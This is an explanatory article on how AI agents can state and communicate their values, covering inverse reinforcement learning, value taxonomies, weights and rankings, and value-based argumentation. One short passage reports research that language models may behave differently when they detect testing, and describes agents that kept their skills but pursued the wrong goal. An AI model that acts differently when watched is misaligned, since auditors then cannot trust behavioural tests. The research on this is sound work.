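# How an AI agent can communicate the values behind its choices to other agents and to people

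## Why an aligned agent would need to state its values

Value alignment is the task of making an artificial agent act, and keep acting, in accordance with the values of the people it affects. An agent here is a program or robot that chooses among actions without a person approving each one, such as one that plans a delivery route or sorts applications for a flat. Most alignment research concerns how the agent chooses. A narrower question is how it can show people and other agents which values lay behind a choice. This question arises because observers see the agent's actions but not its values, and quite different values can lead to the same action. Many answers draw on formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that treats reasons as arguments that attack one another and computes which of them can be accepted.

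### The basic terms

Suppose a family has an agent plan its dinners. A *value* is an abstract standard, such as health or thrift, that an agent uses to judge options in many situations. Health, for example, matters both in choosing tonight's dinner and in deciding whether to take the stairs. A *goal* is a particular result to bring about, such as a cooked dinner with two vegetables by seven o'clock. A *preference* ranks options, such as lentil soup over frozen pizza. A *norm* is a shared expectation about behaviour in a group, and violating it can bring sanctions. In this family, nobody serves meat on Sundays, when the vegetarian grandmother comes, and anyone who does is scolded. The family's *value system* is the set of values it holds and their relative importance, expressed as a ranking (health above thrift) or as weights. The agent is aligned with the family if its dinners serve that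 value system, and it stays aligned only if it adapts when the family's priorities change, as they might after someone loses a job.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, found that researchers use values, goals and preferences interchangeably as the thing to align with. They treat values as the most general of the three, with goals forming when a value is applied in a context and preferences following from both. They also warn that auditing an agent's goals will not necessarily reveal the values behind them. For example, the goal of serving two vegetables by seven could come from a concern for health or from a glut in the garden.

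*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates value alignment from alignment with instructions, intentions and preferences. It calls value alignment the most advanced of the four because it requires a system to tell right from wrong. Most of the papers McKinlay and colleagues reviewed follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. As *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) summarises it, values form a system in which some support each other and others conflict, as power and achievement do with benevolence and universalism. An observer therefore learns little from a bare list of values. Nearly everyone values both health and thrift, for example, but households differ in which they put first when the two conflict.

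### Alignment as a repeated process

McKinlay and colleagues based their account on a review of the field, starting with a Scopus search that returned 734 computer-science papers. After screening these and following up references, they kept 172. They labelled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, then coded 85 in full. The papers they left out of this last step dealt mainly with the governance of AI, the moral status of machines or one specific value. The coding produced six themes: the motives and approaches of the research, its challenges, values themselves, cognitive processes in humans and machines, teams of humans and agents, and the design of value-aligned systems.

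From these themes, the reviewers described alignment as a loop with two parts. In the first, people and agents identify values, communicate them, interpret them in context and use them to make decisions. In the second, which the reviewers call calibration, they evaluate the result, give feedback and adjust. The process moves back and forth between the two because values change at different speeds. The relevant values may change from one decision to the next, as when a care robot leaves a patient's room and meets a nurse in the corridor. A user's priorities change more slowly, and a society's change over decades. Communication matters throughout the loop because a person who cannot see how an agent has interpreted their values has no good way to notice a mistake.

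The review found no research explicitly aimed at improving how values, goals and preferences can be expressed. Calibration had received little attention, and most papers aligned just two agents. Most evaluations relied on simulations or proofs, with no shared test scenarios and few human participants. The review covered only peer-reviewed work in English up to November 2023, and one person coded the papers. Much of the work on agents built from large language models came later. Zeng and colleagues cover some of it, drawing on over 200 publications, but they leave out the values of individuals.

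### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose two meal planners, A and B, each score every dinner from 0 to 10 for health and for thrift, then choose the dinner with the highest weighted sum. A gives health a weight of 0.8 and thrift 0.2, while B gives health 0.2 and thrift 0.8.

| Dinner | Health | Thrift | Planner A's total | Planner B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil soup | 8 | 7 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
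| Frozen pizza, usual price | 3 | 5 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Frozen pizza, on offer | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

While pizza sells at its usual price, both planners choose soup every night. Watching them for a year would not distinguish them, because soup is better on both health and price, so a planner with any positive weights will pick it. When the shop discounts pizza, B switches to it and A does not. If the two weights add up to one, a planner still chooses soup whenever its weight on health exceeds 2/7. An observer who sees a planner choose soup therefore learns only that this weight is between 2/7 and 1, which is most of the range.

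Computer scientists meet the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out from an agent's behaviour the reward function it maximises. A reward function attaches a number to each state of the world. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a theorem of Ng and Russell: a policy π (a rule that gives the agent's action in every state) is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every alternative action a,

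$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

$P_a$ contains the probabilities that action a moves the agent from each state to each other state, and $P_\pi$ contains the same probabilities for the actions the agent takes. I is the identity matrix, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The inequalities mean that the action taken is worth at least as much in the long run as any other. Each inequality rules out some candidate reward functions, just as the pizza offer ruled out weights below 2/7, but infinitely many may remain.

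Some of the reward functions that fit an agent's observed behaviour differ only in their units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it doesn't matter which set is the true one. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since it makes every action equally good. Other reward functions fit the observed behaviour but would lead the agent to act differently elsewhere, and these cause the problem. Amin and Singh give the example of a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x carries a reward, or perhaps a second square, y, carries a smaller one and happens to lie on the way. The agent's path fits both explanations. To learn whether y matters and how much, an observer would need to see the agent in a maze with different walls, where y is near and x is far.

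Trained systems can diverge in the same way. In a gridworld from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents could collect apples, which earned reward, and shields, which protected them from monsters. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so for agents trained on 25-step episodes, always preferring shields worked about as well as preferring them only when monsters were present. In longer episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, and the two preferences then led to different behaviour. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered monster-free situations and generalised correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that kept its skill at solving game levels in new conditions but lost the goal of collecting the coin.

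Language models may also respond to signs that someone is testing them. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that when behaviour can depend on such signs, a finite set of behavioural tests does not identify a single policy, but only a class of policies that all comply when tested. The proof depends on assumptions about what policies can express and what testers can observe. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports the ambiguity as a probability distribution over reward functions, which it infers from pairs of model outputs and which narrows as evidence accumulates. The researchers tested this method mainly on a model trained to be less toxic, where they knew the true reward because they had set it.

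A reward function is also only a stand-in for a value system. It resembles one most closely when the reward is a weighted sum of observable features, as with the two planners. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that attributing goals to a system measures how well a formal model fits it, never an objective property. If that is right, "the agent's values" is shorthand for the description that best predicts and explains its choices. The practical problem remains, because two descriptions that fit the agent's past choices equally well can still predict different future ones.

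### When conduct is enough

An agent might nonetheless be aligned, and its owner might verify this, without the agent stating any values. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines alignment by conduct alone. A robot is exactly aligned with a person when no policy would score higher on the person's reward function, even if the robot's own reward function is different. By this definition, planner B was perfectly aligned with a family that puts health first until the day of the pizza offer. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is often unnecessary to identify a unique reward function, because all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome in the given application.

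A tester can also build environments for the agent instead of only watching it. In Amin and Singh's method, the tester first has the agent choose directly between states to find the best and the worst. The tester then offers each remaining state against a gamble between those two, changing the odds until the agent switches its choice, which reveals how much it values that state. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the tester will accept. Brown and colleagues need less testing because they ask only whether the agent is aligned, not what its rewards are. They prove that two specially built environments are enough to determine this, within a tolerance, for every environment with the same states and human reward function.

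These results assume that the agent is rational, that the tester can see its whole policy in each environment, and, for the two-environment result, that the tester knows their own reward function. When the tester can only ask a black-box agent what it would do in particular states, exact verification is impossible, because the agent could answer a question correctly now and incorrectly later. Brown and colleagues also built tests for a driving simulation from preferences between pairs of trajectories. With simulated human preferences, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them used six questions. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

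On this evidence, an agent's conduct is enough when the tests cover the situations in which it is used, it behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, and the people concerned need only be assured that it will act well. A lift controller meets these conditions, and so does the meal planner as long as menus and prices don't change. A statement of values never replaces a record of good behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that claims about a system's inner character cannot make up for repeated harm.

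### Four uses of a statement

Outside those conditions, a statement can supply information about an agent's values that its conduct leaves out. McKinlay and colleagues describe a study by Siebert and co-workers that provides a little evidence of this in people. The study estimated participants' value rankings from the motivations they gave and the choices they made. Adding the choices improved the estimate only slightly over the motivations alone. That may mean that people report different values from the ones that drive them, and an agent's statement can also be false or mistaken. Even a true statement can be useless if its form doesn't suit whoever will use it.

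An *auditor* compares the agent with an outside standard, and needs the whole value system with exact priorities. Brown and colleagues show that if a rational robot states its reward weights, the auditor needs only one query. The auditor checks the answer against a list of inequalities worked out in advance from the human's reward function, and the same list works for every robot. For the planners, the only requirement on the list is that the weight on health be above 2/7. An auditor can't do this check on a statement that names principles without ranking them, because when two of those principles conflict, the auditor can't tell a breach from a permitted choice. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 queries that set one principle against another in the written guidelines developers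 use to train their models. They found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities, and models from four developers prioritized different values.

Exact weights are of little use for *correction by the people affected*. According to McKinlay and colleagues, people struggle to express values apart from concrete examples, so they need to see a priority at work in cases they recognise. One of the reviewers' examples is a social-media user who once wanted entertainment and now wants to protect their mental health, so a recommender that was aligned with them no longer is. To correct this, the user has to find out that the system still prioritises entertainment, tell it what they now want, and then see how it has interpreted the correction. The system's statement of its values can leave out those the user has no stake in, but it has to be current.

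*Prediction by another agent* requires priorities in a form that agent can compute with. Suppose a second program orders the family's groceries and must predict whether the planner will request lentils next week. It needs the planner's priorities and the grounding of each value, meaning its link to observable features such as price or fibre content. It doesn't need an argument that the priorities are good, or any priorities that will never affect an order. Brown and colleagues suggest that their tests could help establish whether two robots can work together. Tzeng and Dignum, in a position paper without experiments, want agents to reason about one another's values and negotiate a compromise. Each agent would then also have to know where the other can compromise. All such prediction depends on the agent acting consistently on its stated values.

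An applicant who wants to contest an agent's decision to turn them down for a flat gains little from the agent's general ranking of values. They want to know which values counted in this case, and against what. Tzeng and Dignum hold that an explanation should cover the values considered and the reasoning behind the trade-off, as well as the action. Their example of a polluting factory shows why naming the values is not enough. One person defends the factory as good for the community because it brings jobs, while another opposes it as bad for the community because it pollutes the surroundings. Both appeal to the same value. To dispute an agent's decision in such a case, an objector needs to know that it counted the jobs and left out the pollution, not only that it decided "for the community".

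## Representing values so that someone else can read them

The two people arguing about the factory both say "good for the community", but each means something different by it. To settle such differences, a readable value statement needs four parts: the value's name, its grounding in something observable (such as the number of jobs or the level of smoke), its importance relative to other values, and the context in which all this holds. Context matters because a town may put jobs first in a slump and clean air first in a boom. If a part is missing, readers will supply their own version, perhaps without noticing.

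Some programs serve a value without representing it explicitly. Morgan and Wyner's survey of 57 papers, *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, describes a program for allocating school places whose purpose is to improve educational equality. Its rules refer to facts such as whether a pupil passed a grade threshold or has a disability, but never to equality, so a parent could read every rule without learning what the rules were for. Most of the surveyed papers instead represent values explicitly, as objects or functions that the program reasons with and could therefore send to someone else.

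### Where the names come from

Many researchers who follow Schwartz's theory also use its names for values. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs tied to feeling and distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) divides these more finely into 19, and data from 6,059 people in ten countries supported the distinctions.

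Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Openness-to-change values, such as stimulation, sit opposite conservation values, such as tradition. The circle helps a reader guess what a statement of values leaves out. For example, someone who puts tradition first probably doesn't rate stimulation highly. Morgan and Wyner report that many papers borrow only some of the ten values, which may lose these relations. The circle describes people's values, but a designer can give a program high weights on both tradition and stimulation. A reader should therefore make such guesses about a program only if they know its designer followed the theory.

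The same value name can also mean different things in different lists. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark for the values of AI agents, draws on several inventories from psychology, one of which defines privacy as the importance of having time alone. If a software agent reported that it gives privacy a high priority, most users would think of their personal data, so the name needs at least a definition beside it.

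### From an abstract value to a measurable property

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) proposes a structure that holds all four parts. Its running example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. In design meetings, potential users raised fairness as an important value. A community of single mothers understood it as balanced give and take, because they didn't want members who asked for help and never offered any. Volunteers supporting older people rejected that reading because the people they helped rarely volunteered. These volunteers understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among themselves.

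The framework records both readings in a *value taxonomy*, written V = (N, E, I). N is a set of nodes, which are either labels, such as "fairness" or "balanced give and take", or properties that a computer can check. E is a set of arrows from more general nodes to more specific ones. A node can have several parents, so "equal treatment" can sit under both "equality" and "social justice", but the arrows never form a loop. Properties appear only at the bottom, where they ground the labels above them. The third part, I, gives each node an importance or marks its importance as undefined.

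Osman and d'Inverno place two properties under "balanced give and take". The first compares how often a member asks for help with how often others choose that member to help. They imagine a community that starts with this property, finds that it shuts out people who volunteer but are never picked, and adds the second, which compares requests with offers of help. A third property, under "balanced division of labour", requires the difference between the actual distribution of tasks and an equal one to stay below a threshold.

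Writing a property down lets others find mistakes in it. In words, the single mothers' rule is that members should not ask for more help than they volunteer. But the published formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and its satisfaction score rises as members ask for more. A reader given only the label "balanced give and take" could not discover that the program rewarded the opposite.

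Importance runs from −1, for a value the holder opposes, to 1. Osman and d'Inverno require it to be coherent, meaning a parent's importance must follow from its children's. The order of the children must not matter, children of equal importance must give the parent that same importance, and raising a child's importance must never lower the parent's. These conditions make the parent's importance some kind of average, and they use the simple average in their example.

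When the context changes, the framework keeps the nodes and assigns new importances. The volunteers for older people give 0.9 to the even division of tasks and zero to the two properties about requests. The single mothers see this new reading of fairness and decide to adopt part of it. They give 0.8 to the balance of requests and offers and 0.7 to the division of tasks, and drop the remaining property. If fairness has only these two branches, its importance is their average, 0.75. An outsider could learn very little from that figure alone, because many combinations of branches have the same average.

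Finally, the framework scores how well the behaviour of a person, program or community e serves the taxonomy in context c:

$$A(e, V_c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p} I_c(p)\cdot sd(e,p)$$

Here p runs over the n properties, $I_c(p)$ is the importance of a property and $sd(e,p)$ is the degree to which e satisfies it. Suppose the balance of requests has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and the division of tasks has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9. The score is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475. Because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than the sum of their importances, even a community that satisfied both completely would score only 0.75. An agent that reports its alignment as 0.475 also has to send the taxonomy, or the recipient won't know that the maximum is 0.75 and will think a middling result is worse than it is.

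The framework also has a notation for what one party believes another's taxonomy to be. An agent could use it to distinguish its own idea of fairness from what it believes a partner's to be. Osman and d'Inverno illustrate the model with a worked example but do not test it in an experiment. Users agree on the labels, but engineers have the difficult task of writing the properties, and some values may be impossible to express that way. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) sorts alignment papers by whether they treat values as measurable, meaning that they can be recorded as data with negligible loss of precision. A taxonomy that ends in checkable properties can include a value such as beauty only as an abstract label or through some measurable substitute.

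### Weights, rankings and partial orders

An agent can state the importance of its values as numerical weights, a complete ranking, or a partial order, which ranks some pairs of values and leaves others unranked. Morgan and Wyner found all three in the literature. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how weights differ from a complete ranking. A driver values efficiency, measured by travel time, and sustainability, measured by fuel use. Scores nearer zero are better for both, and the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability.

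| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| By the motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway even though it is slower and efficiency matters more to them, because the fuel saved makes up for the lost time. A complete ranking, "efficiency above sustainability", doesn't show how much fuel must be saved to make up for a given delay. If the recipient assumes that the higher value always decides, it will wrongly predict that the driver goes through the city centre. Tzeng and Dignum likewise warn that when two values compete, the more important one may not lead to the best solution.

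Weights give the exchange rate between values, but only for particular units. Suppose another agent measures fuel in a unit twice as large. The sustainability scores halve to −1.0 and −0.6, the totals become −4.6 and −4.8, and the same weights now select the city centre. So an agent that sends "2 and 1" must also send the scale on which it measured each value. A ranking doesn't depend on units, so two agents can exchange rankings before agreeing on how to measure anything.

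Neither weights nor a complete ranking can express that two values are incomparable. Suppose the driver's father is buried in a cemetery on a third, slower route, and the driver won't say how many minutes passing it is worth. Any positive weight on remembrance specifies that number, and a weight of zero means that remembrance doesn't matter. A complete ranking has to put remembrance above efficiency, below it or level with it, and ranking them level would misrepresent a driver who can't compare them. If the driver were indifferent between the two routes, taking a minute off the faster one would settle the choice, but a driver who can't compare them may still hesitate.

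With a partial order, the agent can rank safety above efficiency and remembrance without ranking those two against each other. The recipient then gets no prediction when those two conflict, but it learns to ask the driver in that case. Osman and d'Inverno think people may find partial orders more natural to give. They use numbers because computers reason with them more easily, and suggest converting one into the other. Any such conversion adds a comparison that the person declined to make, so a recipient who wants to know what the driver said needs the original order too. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), which extends the learning problem to groups, defines even the grounding as a set of orderings, one for each value, on the assumption that people can judge alignment qualitatively.

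### Learning a value system that nobody has written down

Few people could give weights for their values, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer the weights in two separate steps. They start from a list of value names already drawn up for the domain.

The first step learns the grounding of each value from comparisons. An expert looks at two trajectories, such as two complete routes, and judges how much better one serves a single value, say comfort. The judgement is a number y between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the two are equally good and a number near 1 means that the first is far better:

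$$y = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)} + e^{A(\tau')}}$$

A(τ) is the first trajectory's alignment with the value and A(τ′) is the second's. A neural network then learns a reward for each action in each state, so that the rewards along the trajectories match the experts' numbers. The method uses degrees because the second step adds the values together. Knowing only that one route is more comfortable wouldn't show how much extra travel time the comfort could outweigh.

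Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that every trajectory in the data receives its true score plus a constant if the network can represent the true rewards, it fits the comparisons as well as possible, and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories. The constant is the same for every trajectory, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest under any set of weights.

The second step keeps the groundings fixed and learns one agent's weights from its choices. It treats the agent j as maximising a single combined reward,

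$$R_j(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, R_{v_i}(s,a),$$

where $R_{v_i}(s,a)$ measures how well action a in state s serves value i, and $w_i$ is the weight of that value. The algorithm begins with arbitrary weights and works out how an agent with those weights would behave. It compares how often that agent and the real one take each action in each state, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

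The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In one, Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise balances professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, against proximity, meaning saving lives even at great risk. The environment has 1,200 states, and the rewards depend on context in ways that make the groundings hard to learn. The learned groundings still agreed with the true ones on over 98% of test comparisons for every set of weights. The method also recovered the weights almost exactly, estimating 0.401 and 0.601 for an agent whose true weights were 0.4 and 0.6.

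In Roadworld, agents drive through a network of 714 road segments adapted from a map of Shanghai, and they value sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method learned the groundings almost perfectly because each value corresponded directly to one feature of the road. It learned the weights less accurately. For an agent that gave sustainability 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, it returned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. These weights led to the same choice of routes as the true ones, apart from ties, and matched the agent's preferences on 95% of randomly chosen pairs of trajectories. They were wrong because fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so different weights could produce the same driving.

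This is the same ambiguity as with the two meal planners, except that the groundings are now known. A second program could use the learned weights to predict the driver's routes on the same map. But an auditor who read them as the driver's priorities would conclude that the driver gave sustainability about 15% of the weight, when the driver gave it none. On a road where travel time and fuel use don't rise together, such as a fast but steep one, the true and learned weights could lead to different choices.

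The results are also less noisy than those from a trial with people would be. The researchers calculated the comparisons from the true rewards instead of asking human experts, and in the second step they used the agents' full policies, not a sample of journeys. They suggest that people could instead rate journeys on a simple scale. Their model gives each agent one fixed set of weights, although they note that a driver might favour efficiency in general and sustainability in densely populated areas. It also assumes that everyone in the domain understands the values in roughly the same way.

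### Equal weights, different groundings

That last assumption can fail even when two agents exchange honest and exact messages. Suppose agents A and B both allocate parcels for a food bank, and each gives fairness a weight of 0.7 and speed a weight of 0.3. Twelve parcels have to go to two households, a large one that needs nine and a small one that needs three. The food bank has already packed two crates of six, so an equal split is quicker (scoring 0.9 for speed) than a split of nine and three (0.6).

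Agent A grounds fairness in equal shares. It divides the difference between the households' parcels by twelve and subtracts the result from 1, so an equal split scores 1 and a nine-to-three split scores 0.5. Agent B grounds fairness in need. Its score is the proportion of need met in the household that fares worse. An equal split scores 0.67 because the large household gets six of the nine parcels it needs, and the nine-to-three split scores 1 because both households get all they need.

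| Allocation | A's fairness score | B's fairness score | Speed | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six and six | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Nine and three | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

A sends the message "fairness 0.7, speed 0.3". B recognises both names and finds that the weights match its own. It predicts that A will send nine parcels to the large household, but A sends six to each household.

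B may then make a worse mistake than its failed prediction by concluding that A overstated how much it cares about fairness, although A told the truth. Under B's grounding, only an agent that gave fairness a weight below about 0.47 would choose the equal split. An algorithm that used B's grounding to learn A's weights from its behavior would make the same mistake.

A can prevent the misunderstanding by sending its formula for fairness along with the weight, whereas more precise weights wouldn't help. With the formula, B can calculate A's totals and predict the equal split. B may still think that equal shares are the wrong way to feed households of different sizes, but it now knows that it disagrees with A's formula.

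### Language-model agents

A meal-planning agent that has explicit weights for its values can copy those weights from its code into a message. An agent built on a large language model usually has no explicit weights to copy. Morgan and Wyner classify these models as bottom-up systems, which learn their behaviour from data and reason implicitly. Their values show in what they write and do, and other people have to build a structured representation from that evidence.

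One way to represent values is to derive them from text. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of the value preferences of language models in everyday dilemmas, describes earlier work in which researchers grouped similar passages from social media or from conversations with AI systems, then named the groups. The names are therefore the researchers' interpretation. The paper also cites a warning that such methods can reproduce cultural and social biases in the training data.

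Another way is to start from a constitution, a document in which a developer sets out principles for its model. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses a prompt to turn passages of a constitution into about 70 named values with short definitions. The prompt forbids phrases that balance a value against other concerns unless the source insists on them, because each definition should cover only what its value favors and leave opposing concerns to the other values. The researchers also used this format for 266 values that Huang and colleagues had found in conversations with the chatbot Claude.

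Definitions of this kind supply the name and part of the grounding. A definition of honesty might include the rule that the model should not mislead people, without specifying how much kindness it would give up to avoid misleading someone, or whether the answer changes between a medical question and a birthday speech. The model can write down a weight for each case if asked, but that weight is new text and might not determine its next choice. To estimate the priorities independently, a reader would have to observe the model's choices in cases where honesty and kindness conflict. Where the two lead to the same answer, the reader would face the same difficulty as in Roadworld.

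## How a ranking of values decides which argument wins

Someone who knows that a meal planner ranks health above thrift still has to work out why it chose soup tonight. The ranking affects the choice only when the argument for one dinner conflicts with the argument for another. Formal argumentation makes explicit how the ranking settles these conflicts, because it can compute from an agent's ranking which arguments that agent accepts.

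### Attack and defence

The usual starting point is the *argumentation framework* that the computer scientist Dung proposed in 1995. It is a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and attacks records which argument attacks which. The content of the arguments plays no part in the calculation. Suppose a family is discussing dinner:

- *Soup*: we should cook lentil soup tonight.
- *Stale*: the lentils are past their date. This attacks *soup*.
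- *New packet*: we bought fresh lentils yesterday. This attacks *stale*.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member, so no conflict-free set contains both *soup* and *stale*. A set *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. *Soup* alone does not attack *stale*, but a set that also contains *new packet* does. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*, and a *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not part of any larger one. A preferred extension represents a position that someone could hold against every objection raised.

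*Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2008) defines the more cautious *grounded extension* as the smallest conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. The procedure for building it accepts every argument that nothing attacks, discards whatever those arguments attack, and repeats with what remains. Here it accepts *new packet*, discards *stale*, and then accepts *soup*. This set is also the only preferred extension.

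The grounded and preferred extensions differ once a child proposes pizza. *Soup* and *pizza* attack each other, because the family will cook only one dinner. The grounded extension shrinks to *new packet*, because each dinner can be defended against the other only by first accepting it. There are now two preferred extensions, one with soup and one with pizza. Both are defensible, and Dung's framework gives no reason to favour either.

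### Audiences

Value-based argumentation adds the missing information. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, starts from the philosopher Chaim Perelman's view that the force of an argument depends on the audience it addresses. His *value-based argumentation framework* has five parts:

$$VAF = \langle AR,\ attacks,\ V,\ val,\ P \rangle$$

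AR and attacks are the same as in Dung's framework. V is a set of values, and val assigns each argument the one value that accepting it would promote or defend. P is the set of possible *audiences*. An audience is a ranking of the values in V, so two people who rank them identically belong to the same audience.

An attack no longer succeeds automatically. Bench-Capon uses the word *defeat* for a successful attack, and defines it separately for each audience a:

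$$defeats_a(x,y) \iff attacks(x,y)\ \text{and not}\ val(y) >_a val(x)$$

If x attacks y, x defeats y unless the audience ranks y's value above x's. So an attack succeeds if both arguments serve the same value, or if the audience has not ranked the two values. We can find what an audience accepts by deleting the attacks that fail for it and treating the rest as an ordinary Dung framework. For example, if *soup* serves health, *pizza* serves thrift, and each attacks the other, an audience that puts health first deletes the attack from *pizza* and accepts *soup*. An audience that puts thrift first does the reverse.

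Bench-Capon proves that an audience with a complete ranking of values has exactly one preferred extension, provided that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value. In a cycle that involves more than one value, at least one argument attacks an argument for a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle.

An argument is *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, *subjectively acceptable* if some audiences do, and *indefensible* if none does. Suppose a proposal faces an objection from health, which only an argument from thrift answers, and an objection from thrift, which only an argument from health answers. Dung's framework accepts the proposal because every objection has an answer. But whichever value an audience puts first, the objection based on that value withstands its answer, so every audience rejects the proposal, which makes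 it indefensible. *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2005) uses a structure of this kind to prove that an argument's acceptance in Dung's framework doesn't guarantee that any audience will accept it.

### The diabetic and the borrowed insulin

Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal theorists Coleman and Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he collapses into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She isn't home, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The dispute is over whether he was justified and whether he owes her compensation.

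| Argument | Content | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Hal may use another person's property to save his life | Life | – |
| Ownership | It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights | Property | Necessity |
| Compensation | If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | Property | Ownership |
| Poverty | Nobody should die for being poor, so Hal need not pay | Life | Compensation |

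Coleman's version has only the arguments *necessity*, *ownership* and *compensation*. Both audiences then accept *necessity* and *compensation*, so Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. Christie adds *poverty*, reasoning that if Hal could take the insulin even when he was too poor to pay, he has no duty to pay when he can.

When all four arguments are considered, *poverty* defeats *compensation* for an audience that ranks life above property. Nothing else attacks *ownership*, so this audience accepts it, but its attack on *necessity* fails because life outranks property. The audience therefore accepts *necessity*, *ownership* and *poverty*, and concludes that Hal may take the insulin and owes nothing.

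For an audience that ranks property above life, the attack from *poverty* on *compensation* fails. *Compensation* then defeats *ownership*, which leaves *necessity* with no attacker. This audience accepts *necessity*, *compensation* and *poverty*, so it concludes that Hal may take the insulin and must pay.

The two audiences share the same arguments, attacks and values, and differ only in how they rank life and property. That difference affects only whether Hal must pay. They have no reason to debate whether he could take the insulin, since *necessity* is objectively acceptable. Dung's framework would not show this agreement because it leaves out values, so *poverty* defeats *compensation*, and *ownership* survives and defeats *necessity*.

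The ranking also shows which further arguments are worth making. Someone who wants Hal to pay might object that poverty is no defence for theft, since courts prosecute starving people who steal food. That objection is based on the value of property, so the life-first audience can disregard its attack on *poverty*. The property-first audience already wants Hal to pay. Only another argument based on the value of life could change the life-first audience's mind.

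The life-first audience accepts both *necessity* and *ownership*, even though one attacks the other. *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks* objects that frameworks give unintended results when they let an attack fail against a stronger argument. One alternative is for the stronger argument to defeat its attacker. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon reply that this erases the difference between an argument that has lost and one that a person must acknowledge but does not follow. Their reply is convincing for reasons to act, because someone can believe both that Hal infringed Carla's rights and that he was right to do it. The reply doesn't help with beliefs, because nobody can consistently accept that the same lentils are both stale and fresh.

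### Facts come first for everyone

Suppose an opponent now argues that Hal endangered Carla's life by using her insulin. This argument, *danger*, serves life and attacks *necessity*. *Compensation* attacks *danger*, because Carla is in no danger if Hal properly compensates her. For the life-first audience, *poverty* has already defeated *compensation*, so *danger* defeats *necessity*. The property-first audience keeps *compensation*, which defeats *danger*, so only this audience accepts *necessity*, the argument for saving Hal's life, even though it ranks life second.

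Hal can answer that he checked and that Carla had plenty of insulin. This argument, *supply*, concerns a fact. Bench-Capon treats fact as an extra value that every audience must rank highest, so *supply* defeats *danger* for everyone.

| Arguments considered | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, ownership, compensation | Hal may take it and must pay | Hal may take it and must pay |
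| With poverty | Hal may take it and need not pay | Hal may take it and must pay |
| With danger | Hal may not take it | Hal may take it and must pay |
| With supply | Hal may take it and need not pay | Hal may take it and must pay |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the philosopher John Searle's idea of *direction of fit* to justify ranking facts above values. Beliefs have to fit the world as it is, whereas actions change the world to fit what an agent wants. People with different values may therefore reasonably choose different actions, but anyone who ranks a value above a fact is engaging in wishful thinking.

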